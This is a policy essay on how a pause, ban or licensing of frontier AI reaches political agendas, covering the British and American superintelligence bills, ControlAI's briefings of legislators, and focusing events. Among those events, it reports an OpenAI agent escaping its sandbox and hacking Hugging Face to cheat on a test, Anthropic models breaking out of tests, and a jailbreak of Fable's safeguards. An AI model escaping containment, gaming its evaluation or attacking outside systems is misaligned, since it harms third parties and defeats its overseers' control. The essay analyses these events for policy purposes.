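|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet study | 1 | 40 | 2.5% |
| Study and advocacy, audit law 10 points less likely | 4 | 40 | 10% |
| The same, and the government uses the power half the time | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| Study and advocacy, audit law 2 points more likely | 0.4 | 40 | 1% |

Most of the disagreement is about the 40. Someone who thinks a pause would save many lives might choose 4,000. Someone who expects secret projects to defeat it within a year might choose 2, in which case even quiet study would be worthwhile only if the chance of needing a pause were at least 50 per cent. A critic could also subtract something for the danger that a government would misuse a power to halt AI, since it would hold that power whether or not the need ever arose. Each side has to choose its own numbers and write them down to do the calculation.

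People who doubt that a slowdown is wise can still support preparing for one. Tim Fist, Saif Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, but they warn that their preferred form of pacing will be impossible without preparation now. They want measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the danger never appears, and that do not penalise the more cautious companies and countries. Their list includes technology for verifying agreements between states that distrust each other, and more government expertise in automated AI research. It also includes extending America's lead over China to gain time and bargaining power, which could make Beijing less willing to agree to a slowdown that works only if both countries take part.

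The distinction between study and advocacy matters most to officials with little influence to spare. A department can test inspection equipment and draft a legal power without recommending that anyone use it, and so avoid the political damage that advocacy would cause. This works only while the study stays uncontroversial. If a newspaper reports that the government is secretly planning to shut down the AI industry, the department will suffer that damage anyway.

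## Bringing an option back through briefings, draft laws and other institutions

An option that was dropped for a poor reason, or never raised, can get onto the agenda without a crisis. Its supporters can brief legislators one at a time, draft it as a law, or take it to an institution that has not yet rejected it. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence tried all three methods in 2025 and 2026, and their efforts provide much of the evidence on how well these methods work.

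### Briefing legislators one at a time

ControlAI built its Direct Institutional Plan on the belief that most legislators have never rejected a ban on superintelligence, because nobody has explained the subject to them. The plan has four steps:

1. Attention: staff get a meeting with a legislator.
2. Information: they explain what superintelligence is, why some experts think it could cause human extinction, and what would stop anyone from building it. The document they share most is a short 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, in which leading researchers and company heads called extinction risk a global priority.
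3. Persuasion: the legislator comes to care about the problem.
4. Action: they find something that this particular legislator can do, since most have little power on their own.

The campaign spent most of its first year on attention and information, and was moving on to action by February 2026. It deliberately skipped persuasion, which the plan's originator calls the easiest step because legislators who hear about a risk of extinction naturally care about staying alive. If he is right, advisers who wait for the Overton window to move before mentioning extinction don't need to.

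In February 2026 ControlAI reported that it had briefed over 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 supported its campaign. The statement they signed describes extinction risk as a priority, warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. It does not mention a ban or a pause. A record of how much support each option has should therefore count the 112 as supporters of binding regulation, which is a much broader option than a ban or a pause.

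A critic counted about 35 MPs among the signatories, or 5 per cent of the 650 members of the House of Commons. The others sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Signing also takes little effort. In the same month, 33 MPs signed a motion about the dangers of AI chatbots, so perhaps about that many would sign any text critical of AI. The critic also searched for what five of the MPs had said about AI. Only one, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, had made a speech about superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or remarks about deepfakes or the effect of data centres on the climate.

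ControlAI replied that it had been testing a narrower claim, made by specialists, that raising extinction, superintelligence or binding rules with politicians would not work. The specialists had advised it to talk about current issues instead. More than a hundred lawmakers then signed a statement about all three topics. This is good evidence against the specialists' prediction, as signatures from just 35 MPs would have been. It is much weaker evidence on the critic's main point, which was about whether briefing does more good than, say, paying for better tests of AI models.

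The figure of 112 supporters from 150 briefings probably overstates how well the method would work on legislators in general, because those who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more interested in it than those who ignore the invitation. Estimating a success rate would require the number of invitations and the staff time they took. ControlAI could learn more by approaching legislators in random order. If those it had already briefed asked more parliamentary questions about superintelligence than those still waiting, the briefings would be the likely cause.

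Another participant in the argument divided political acts into fake and real ones. A legislator may sign a vague statement after one meeting, but she has to accept the campaigners' view of the world to pass a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. ControlAI responded by planning a series of public acts for legislators, each harder than the one before. Outsiders can then check how far legislators have gone, because a speech takes more effort than a signature, and asking a prime minister from one's own party to support a particular bill takes more nerve.

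In September 2026, Alex Sobel, an MP from the governing Labour Party, presented a bill to ban superintelligence. He wrote that he had joined more than 125 parliamentarians in supporting ControlAI's call for binding rules. That month, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). In November, Ben Lake led a debate that *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI systems.

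The critic had doubted that AI was a primary concern even for Lake, so the debate is some evidence against the critic. But several AI agents had broken into outside computer systems over the summer, which would have alarmed some MPs whether or not ControlAI had met them. And no legislator had yet voted for a ban. If most of the 125 have still only signed by the end of 2027, the critic's description of the campaign will look right.

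### Two bills to ban superintelligence

A slogan like "ban superintelligence" lets each supporter imagine a different law. Whoever drafts the law has to say which systems it covers, who decides, and what happens to people who break it.

Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. Figueiredo (2026) reported the same day, in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, that the government would not support it. ControlAI wrote the draft with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, and describes it in *UK ASI Draft Bill* as a first step towards an international agreement. A campaign group that writes a bill has the same opportunity to shape the law as a company does, so this draft deserves the same scepticism as Anthropic's.

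US Senator Bernie Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban. He and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill on 23 September, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. Both versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee after the midterms.

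| | UK bill | US bill |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | An AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get round the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police | Systems that surpass human intelligence, could overthrow governments, or have dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands |
| Computing power | Designated suppliers must record who uses it and how much, with no numerical threshold | Training above 10<sup>25</sup> operations triggers the pause |
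| Pause | The government can order a particular developer to stop | Advanced development stops until federal testing and oversight are in place |
| Who enforces it | The Home Secretary | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Highest penalty for a person | Life in prison | 20 years in prison |
| Highest penalty for a company | £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with further daily fines | A "corporate death penalty" |
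| International clauses | The Home Secretary must seek a treaty, convene ministers twice a year and report annually to Parliament | American policy would be to seek a worldwide ban |

The British details come from a May 2026 version of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, and Sobel may have presented a slightly different text. The definition seems to have changed little, since Mondaq (2026) quotes it from the bill in almost the same words. The American definition comes from Sanders's office's description of the US bill, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*.

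The figure of 10<sup>25</sup> comes from Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, and needs checking against the bill. A release from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders compares the bill's prison terms with the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons, though Landes attributes that comparison to press coverage and not to the bill's sponsors.

The American bill combines a pause, a new department and a permanent ban, so it needs three entries in a record of each option's standing. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for all three in November, after her party won both chambers of Congress. Landes objects to headlines that treated Ansari's demands as a single proposal.

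Parts of the British bill can also be used separately. Besides the ban, the draft contains rules for suppliers of computing power, protection for whistleblowers, surprise inspections, and an emergency power to halt a developer's work for up to six months at a time. The government could use that power even against a developer who had obeyed every rule. A minister who thinks a ban is premature might still want some of the other measures and could copy those clauses.

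### What a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would cover

Inspectors can check a numerical threshold in a way that they can't check a term like "advanced AI". Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100 chips that each perform about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second. Together the chips perform 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, so they reach a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a data centre has and how long they have been running can estimate whether the developer crossed the threshold.

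The threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53 and equals the figure that triggers extra duties under the EU's AI Act. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The American pause would therefore apply to models much weaker than the best ones of 2026. Supporters may regard that as a margin of safety, but an opponent could fairly ask for more than a threshold, because it doesn't specify whether a company would have to withdraw models it already sells or only stop training new ones.

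Better algorithms would also make the threshold less effective over time. At the rate Carlsmith cites, a developer could use an eighth of the computation two years later to match a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A drafter could let the new department lower the threshold, but then legislators would be voting without knowing what it would become.

In the American bill, the number triggers only the pause. The permanent ban depends on the definition of superintelligence, which is harder to apply.

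### How definitions cover too much or too little

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a narrower attempt to put superintelligence into British law. The amendment defined it as AI systems that can compromise national security on their own, escape human oversight "and upend international stability". Because of the "and", a lawyer could argue that a system that had escaped human oversight but had not upended international stability did not qualify. A law against such a system might be of little use by the time it plainly met all three conditions.

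Sanders's office uses "or" in its description, so the ability to subvert shutdown commands might be enough by itself to make a model illegal. That could include a fairly ordinary model that disabled a shutdown program during a laboratory test. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders suggests a milder result, in which the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and the destruction only of superintelligence itself. Which description is accurate would depend on the definition in the bill.

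The British definition concerns what a system could do to the state. That avoids arguments over whether a machine is "more intelligent" than a person, but nobody can be sure what a system could do until someone has built it. The draft therefore restricts "precursors", meaning resources, skills and research that bring superintelligence closer. The listed skills are hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. They count only if the system can use them with little human direction. The draft also makes it a crime to pursue automated AI research.

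Invented cases are a good way to find out how far these rules reach.

| Case | Result under the British draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A university trains a model to predict the shapes of proteins | Probably legal | The model has none of the listed skills |
| A security firm trains an agent to break into banks' computers, with their permission, to find weaknesses | Probably a crime, if the agent needs little human direction | Training intended to improve independent hacking counts as helping to develop superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence |
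| A developer lets an AI system choose and run experiments for the next model | A crime, unless a person approves each main stage beforehand | The draft prohibits automated AI research |
| A company trains a superintelligence entirely in Texas | Legal in Britain | The offences cover only activities carried out at least substantially in the United Kingdom |

The security firm is the most awkward case, because its agent protects banks, yet its directors could face life in prison. ControlAI could reply that an agent able to break into banks by itself is dangerous whoever owns it, or it could add an exception for testing under a government permit. Either way, the two sides would be arguing about one clause, which is easier to settle than whether to ban superintelligence.

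Automated research is a harder problem because companies already do some of it. The UK's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in November that developers were using AI to help build their next models, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. The draft would allow this if a person approved the aims and methods at each stage. If an engineer approved two hundred experiments in one morning, a court would have to decide whether that counted as real approval.

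As the Texas case shows, a British ban could not stop superintelligence abroad, so the draft also obliges the government to seek a treaty. It gives this job to the Home Secretary, although the Foreign Office would normally lead. Parliament can require her to seek one and can read her annual report, but it cannot make other countries agree. The American bill faces a further difficulty because the president conducts treaty negotiations, and the day before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, President Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI".

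The draft also contains plain mistakes. For example, section 13(9) makes it an offence to ignore the safety precautions that the government prescribes, but the penalty clause refers to section 13(7), which covers how often the government must review its own assessment. A lawyer could easily correct this, but if it were left in, a court might struggle to punish anyone who ignored the precautions.

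A draft law gives opponents more to attack than a slogan does. If newspapers report that the bill would imprison people who test banks' security, some MPs will dismiss the idea of a ban because of one badly written clause. That is a reason to have unfriendly lawyers review a draft before anyone introduces it.

### The second reading on 13 November

The House of Commons first debates a bill at its second reading. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, Parliament scheduled the second reading of Sobel's bill for 13 November 2026, but the bill was unlikely to get much further.

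The bill probably got no debate that day. Davies described Lake's debate on 19 November as the first in the chamber on regulating advanced AI, and Lake called it "the first ever". Both would have been wrong if MPs had debated Sobel's bill six days earlier. Hansard, the official record of Parliament, would show whether anyone objected to the bill or Sobel moved it to a later date.

If Sobel's bill is not debated, that would be weak evidence of what MPs think about superintelligence. It is a private member's bill, meaning one introduced by a legislator outside the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament has little time for them. The Commons debates them on only a few Fridays a year, and those low on the list often run out of time. The bill still moved a ban on superintelligence to "formally proposed"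 in the Commons, and others can reuse its text.

### Taking the question to another institution

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones try to explain why American policies stay almost unchanged for decades and then change quickly. They attribute much of the stability to policy monopolies, in which a small set of institutions controls a subject and the subject's favourable public image gives outsiders little reason to interfere. People who keep losing under a monopoly can look for another venue, meaning another institution that has some authority over the subject and may see it differently.

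Their best-known example is civil nuclear power. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission and a single joint committee of Congress controlled nuclear policy, and the public heard mostly about cheap, clean electricity. Critics later raised concerns about safety and cost in the courts, at licensing hearings, with state regulators and before other congressional committees. Bad publicity drew in more institutions, which produced more bad publicity. Congress voted to break up the Commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977.

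The theory fits nuclear power well, but a monopoly's failure is easier to identify afterwards than to predict. The theory also does not show that the new policy is better, and Winter and Bullock think nuclear regulation went too far. Companies look for new venues too. A developer that dislikes California's rules can ask Congress to override them.

Authority over AI is already scattered, unlike authority over nuclear power in its early years. In Washington, the White House, the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency and several congressional committees all have some of it. An advocate can therefore find a new venue quickly, but winning there may change little.

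| Venue | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Westminster Hall, the second debating chamber of the Commons | Make a minister respond to MPs | Vote on the subject of the debate |
| A backbench debate in the Commons chamber | Put the views of MPs on record | Make the government act |
| The House of Lords | Amend government bills, so that the Commons has to respond | Overrule the Commons permanently |
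| An American state legislature | Regulate developers who do business in the state | Sign a treaty |
| A local ballot | Block or restrict a data centre | Regulate the models that run in it |

Members of the House of Lords do not stand for election, so they can support a policy without worrying about losing their seats. On 8 January 2026 one peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). Peers raised the subject again on 26 January, and the government answered that people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

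ControlAI cites these January debates as evidence of progress. Its critic replied that the Lords discuss five to ten subjects every working day and have little power. He was right that speeches there have little effect, and the same is true of most bills that start in the Lords. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists a first reading for one such bill on 4 March 2025 and no later stage.

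But peers have more influence when they amend a bill that the government needs. In 2025 the two houses repeatedly sent the Data (Use and Access) Bill back and forth in a dispute over AI and copyright. In 2026 peers proposed amending a cyber security bill to add a "kill switch", a last-resort power for the government to shut down data centres or AI systems. Mondaq reports that the government rejected the idea, but that this did not automatically stop the amendments. An advocate with one sympathetic peer should probably ask for an amendment to a government bill before asking for a speech.

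MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall in December 2025, and a minister had to reply. But MPs may not call a vote on the subject of a debate there, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025). The debate therefore counts as "discussed" on the six-step scale, however strongly the speakers felt.

State legislatures have much more power than either. California could make SB 53 binding because many leading developers are based there, and federal drafters then copied parts of it. Developers who have already complied with a state law also find it harder to tell Congress that nobody could comply. Other states have less influence. Utah's bill on safety plans failed, and even if it had passed, a developer with no customers or offices in Utah could have ignored it. States can also do little about a treaty, since the US Constitution forbids them to make one.

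### Local votes on data centres

American communities voted on roughly 45 ballot measures about data centres in November 2026, and passed about 33 that restricted data centres. Landes takes these figures from Tom's Hardware, which cites someone else's tracking, so they are approximate. A firm count would require collecting the certified results from local election offices and reading each measure. The success rate of restrictions can't be calculated as 33 out of 45, since some of the 45 measures may not have proposed any.

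Landes reports that voters were mostly concerned about electricity bills, noise and pressure on local infrastructure, so the results are weak evidence of public backing for a pause, though its supporters may present them that way. Someone who fears superintelligence may also vote for a data centre because the town needs the tax revenue. Data centres do a lot of work unrelated to AI, and a company that loses a vote in one county can build in the next.

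The measures could still slow AI down. If enough communities refuse data centres, or charge them more for electricity, developers will get new computing power later and at a higher price. Opponents of nuclear power also benefited from arguments about cost that had little to do with accidents. But such a slowdown has no condition for resuming, and nobody would be checking the models during it, so it should not be recorded as a pause. A measure would count as a vote on AI safety only if it mentioned something like the size of a training run or the testing of a model.

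### Asking a citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly gives randomly chosen members of the public time to study a question, hear from experts on several sides and make recommendations. Its members have no donors and no seats to defend, and they have no reputation in the AI field, so they can call for a pause without worrying what colleagues will think.

Ireland used a citizens' assembly to reopen a question that its politicians had long avoided. In 2016 and 2017, 99 citizens and a chair spent five weekends on the country's constitutional restrictions on abortion. A majority recommended allowing abortion without restricting the reasons for it. A parliamentary committee then examined the recommendations, and in a 2018 referendum about two-thirds of voters chose to remove the restrictions. The assembly was not the only cause, since campaigners had worked for this for years, but it showed politicians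 that randomly selected citizens could discuss the subject calmly and support a change.

The British organisation Connected by Data ran a smaller experiment on AI, the People's Panel on AI, around the Bletchley summit in November 2023. About a dozen people, chosen to reflect the population, attended public events about AI, questioned experts and wrote recommendations together. They asked for a global body to govern AI and for citizens to have a central role in British decisions about it. A panel this small can represent the country only roughly. The government had not commissioned it and did not have to respond.

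Organisers can narrow the options in an assembly as easily as officials can in a ministry. If they ask "How can Britain make the most of AI?", hardly anyone will suggest a pause. They would learn more about what members think of a pause by asking "Should Britain support an international limit on the largest training runs, and under what conditions should it end?" They should also publish the list of speakers, since the result would be easy to dismiss if members had heard ten lectures from developers and one from a campaigner.

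A government can also ignore what an assembly recommends. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate assembly "without filter". In 2020 he rejected three of its 149 proposals, and the government and parliament later weakened many others. Before an assembly on AI begins, its organisers should therefore ask ministers to promise to answer each recommendation in writing by a fixed date, with reasons for any they reject.

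## Bringing an option back through incidents, open letters and protest

Even a well-drafted bill can wait for years until something alarms legislators. Kingdon's theory of the policy window describes how the alarm can turn into a law:

1. A problem becomes visible. An accident, a statistic or a run of complaints persuades officials that the government should do something.
2. A proposal is ready. Specialists have usually worked on it for years, often with a different problem in mind.
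3. Politics allows it. An election, a change in the public mood or a new committee chair makes the proposal safer to support.
4. Someone joins the three. Kingdon calls this person a policy entrepreneur, who spends time, money or reputation on presenting the proposal as the answer to the problem while politicians are still listening.

Some policy windows open on a schedule, for example when a law expires or a new Congress meets. Others open after a disaster. They close when officials feel they have dealt with the problem, when an attempt fails and people give up, or when attention moves elsewhere. If people only start drafting a proposal after the disaster, the window usually closes before the proposal is ready.

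A weakness of the theory is that an analyst can fit it to either result, saying that the window was open if a bill passes and that it had closed if the bill fails. To avoid this, the analyst has to write down, before the result is known, which of the four conditions hold.

### Why most events change little

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied American politics after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests greater harm is possible, and affects a particular place or group. The public and officials also learn of it at almost the same time, so officials cannot prepare an explanation first.

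Birkland found that such events did not reliably change policy. Much depended on whether an organised group already had a proposal. Engineers and earth scientists used each large earthquake to argue for research money and safer buildings, while hurricanes long had fewer such advocates. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled oil in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

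Without such a group, officials can treat an accident as one company's mistake. They can also hold a hearing or announce voluntary standards, which lets them say they acted. In 2026 the United States had three events that could have created an opportunity to change AI policy, and several proposals were already in draft.

### The June action against Claude Fable

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic staff. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched off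 both models for everyone within hours.

Fable was a public version of Mythos with safeguards against use for hacking. Researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way round those safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make the model work as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. It also reports Anthropic's reply that the technique had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities.

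On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted American organisations use Mythos again. He lifted the controls on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Fable returned the next day. Under the terms described in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and Mythos stayed limited to approved organisations.

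A government power to take a released model off the market gained standing as a policy option. A directive applied that power to one company for nineteen days, but its legal basis was doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, points out that the Commerce Department had issued three opinions saying that remote use of software is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

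Licensing by statute gained some support too. In its statement, Anthropic objected to the order but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. Rozenshtein also called on Congress to set standards. A pause gained much less support, because the Commerce Department had restricted access to two finished models and Anthropic could keep training the next one.

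### Precedent or arbitrary act

In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Liron Shapira, who hosts a show about AI risk and wants a pause, argues that the precedent set by the government's action matters more than its justification. He says people in the technology industry had thought themselves untouchable, and now nobody can say that a government would never step in. He concedes that the government acted from bad motives and handled it badly.

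The think tank R Street objects to the same action as arbitrary. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* asks why the government left GPT-5.5 alone if the same technique worked on it. It also notes that the administration was already feuding with Anthropic, which had refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. (R Street says that the June executive order "explicitly bars" mandatory licensing, which overstates section 3(c) in the same way as the press reports did.)

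The government had a case for the suspension, which export lawyer Dilyn Loveless presents in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*: export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and a frontier model has both civilian and military uses. If the jailbreak was as dangerous as Sacks claimed, waiting for a new statute would have been reckless. But the Commerce Department published no evidence, so outsiders could not check Sacks's claim.

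Shapira and R Street can both be right because they judge the government's action by different standards. Shapira wanted proof that the government could act, and he got it, at least for an American company that obeys an order and runs its models on servers it controls. R Street wanted a rule that the next company could follow. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts both points, saying that the action established a licensing regime, but an "entirely arbitrary" one with no formal tests or agreed thresholds.

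The government's response to the Hugging Face break-in in July suggests that no rule had emerged. OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, yet the White House was only monitoring the incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident reaches White House; Lawmakers propose emergency kill switch*. Perhaps officials saw a difference between a product on sale and an experiment that had gone wrong, but without published criteria it is unclear whether that difference mattered.

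The Atlantic Council article proposes criteria for suspending a public model. Before suspending one, the government would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence. Under these rules the government might still have shut Fable down for nineteen days, but Anthropic could have appealed against a stated reason instead of negotiating in private.

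The action may also have made licensing harder to defend. The James Madison Institute objected to vetting because a White House could use it to extract concessions, and Anthropic made concessions to get its models back. Supporters of licensing now have to explain how a statute would prevent this.

### The July break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off. The agent got out, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*.

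The break-in fits Birkland's definition much better than the Fable action does. It was sudden, caused damage, and suggested that a more capable agent could do worse. Several members of Congress soon cited it as a reason for their own proposals.

| Proposal | Who linked it to the break-in | Date | Standing in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A power to order developers to shut down or slow a dangerous model | Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | 23 July | Formally proposed |
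| Audits under the FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | 30–31 July | Formally proposed |
| More resources for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Representative Jay Obernolte | July | Discussed |
| Security standards for AI agents | Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler | 3 September | Formally proposed |
| Liability for damage | Senator Josh Hawley | 30 September | Discussed |

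The FRONTIER Act is an example of Kingdon's second step. Its safety rules came from a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, before the attack. Trahan then acted as the policy entrepreneur. When Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken out of tests and entered outside systems, she told colleagues that "we can't run AI safety on the honor system" and called for hearings.

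Lieu and Moran introduced their kill-switch bill only two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so they had probably begun work on it earlier. Lieu also cited the action against Fable in a press release. This supports Shapira's claim about precedent, since a legislator was already using the case to argue for a statutory power.

The milder proposals faced less resistance but would do less. Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, reports that the Gottheimer–Lawler bill would give a federal standards agency a year to write guidance, which most organisations could ignore. Several technology companies supported the bill. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026), the advocate J.B. Branch argued that the break-in showed the limits of voluntary safety practices and called instead for legally enforceable standards. In the same week as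 the Gottheimer–Lawler bill, American officials were urging other G20 governments to take a hands-off approach to AI.

Liability could advance without a new law. On 29 September a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an injunction against further break-ins. The next day Hawley chaired a hearing on rogue AI and described his view of liability as "if you break it, you pay for it". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead. The break-in had drawn their attention to AI agents without giving them any new information about China.

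### Coxon's resignation

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives", and that AI developers sincerely thought their technology might wipe out humanity this decade. One of his posts received more than 172 million views, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*.

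Jacob Coxon revealed what insiders thought rather than a new accident. He said that executives and senior researchers expressed fear in private but chose sensible-sounding words for the press, which is what Kuran means by preference falsification. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, as Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports.

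Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied publicly that Coxon was correct about his former colleagues. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 per cent, and said that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* also reports that both men said current models could not cause extinction, a qualification that spread less widely.

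Coxon left Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares vested, so he gave up money to speak. That is good evidence that he was sincere, but it does little to show whether his forecast is right. National Review raised the suspicion that company heads, by contrast, might welcome rules because they entrench their position.

Pacing gained the most acceptance in the days that followed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for it, and his main rivals agreed. The kill switch gained a Republican sponsor in the Senate, John Kennedy. Coxon had also suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, but the people who controlled Washington still found that unacceptable. President Trump called the warnings "a hoax", and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that industries could "self-regulate".

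Congress also had little time to act before the midterm elections. By 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the window for legislating before the midterms "essentially shut". Twelve days later, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) identified only one AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the vote, and it concerned electricity bills. In Kingdon's terms, the problem was visible and several proposals were ready, but political conditions did not yet allow them to pass.

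### Four open letters

Campaigners can use an open letter to put a demand in the news when they choose, rather than waiting for an accident. The letter's effect depends partly on who signs it.

| Letter | Demand | Signatories | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pause Giant AI Experiments", March 2023 | Developers should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, or governments should make them | More than 30,000, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk | No frontier developer paused |
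| Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | None, beyond making the risk a global priority | Hundreds of experts and public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | The president of the European Commission quoted it in a major speech that September |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 100,000, including Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice | Legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills for a ban eleven months later |

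Company heads could sign the extinction statement because it committed them to nothing. Their signatures made it useful for showing that the danger was a respectable subject, and ControlAI later used it that way, but the statement is poor evidence of support for any particular remedy. The pause letter asked for a specific sacrifice, and few of the people who would have had to make that sacrifice signed the letter.

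People who agree on little else signed the superintelligence statement, such as Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama. The prohibition it calls for would end once certain conditions were met, so it is closer to a long pause than to a permanent ban. Newspapers mostly called it a ban, and the bills that followed included a ban.

A fourth letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in July 2026. Its title suggests a smaller demand, to slow progress without halting it. Two months later, Amodei called his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The shared wording may mean that the letter led to the companies' change of position, but a researcher would first have to check whether executives already used the word "pace" before July and whether any of them had signed the letter.

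People can also use open letters to oppose an option. On 14 June, two days after the order against Fable, cybersecurity specialists published an open letter asking the government to reconsider. More than a hundred leaders in the field took this position. AI Village, which helped to write the letter, accepted in *On Fable and Export Controls* that states may regulate AI companies but called for a more transparent process. The government lifted the controls sixteen days after the letter. By then Anthropic had been negotiating in private for more than two weeks, so the letter may have made no difference.

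### How a letter shows people that they are not alone

Kuran's theory explains how a letter can change what people say without changing what they think. In the earlier example, ten advisers privately favoured a pause, but only one said so, because each of the others was waiting for more people to speak first.

Now suppose an organiser approaches each adviser privately and promises to publish the letter only if all ten sign. Each name will then appear alongside nine others, which is enough to reassure even the most timid adviser. All ten sign, and the minister learns of their support at the same time, so none of them has to go first.

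The advisers also learn about one another. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argues that people often join a collective action only if they know that others know about it too. The minister would learn as much about support for a pause from ten private emails as from a published letter, but with the letter each adviser would also know that the minister, the press and the other nine had all seen the same list of signatories.

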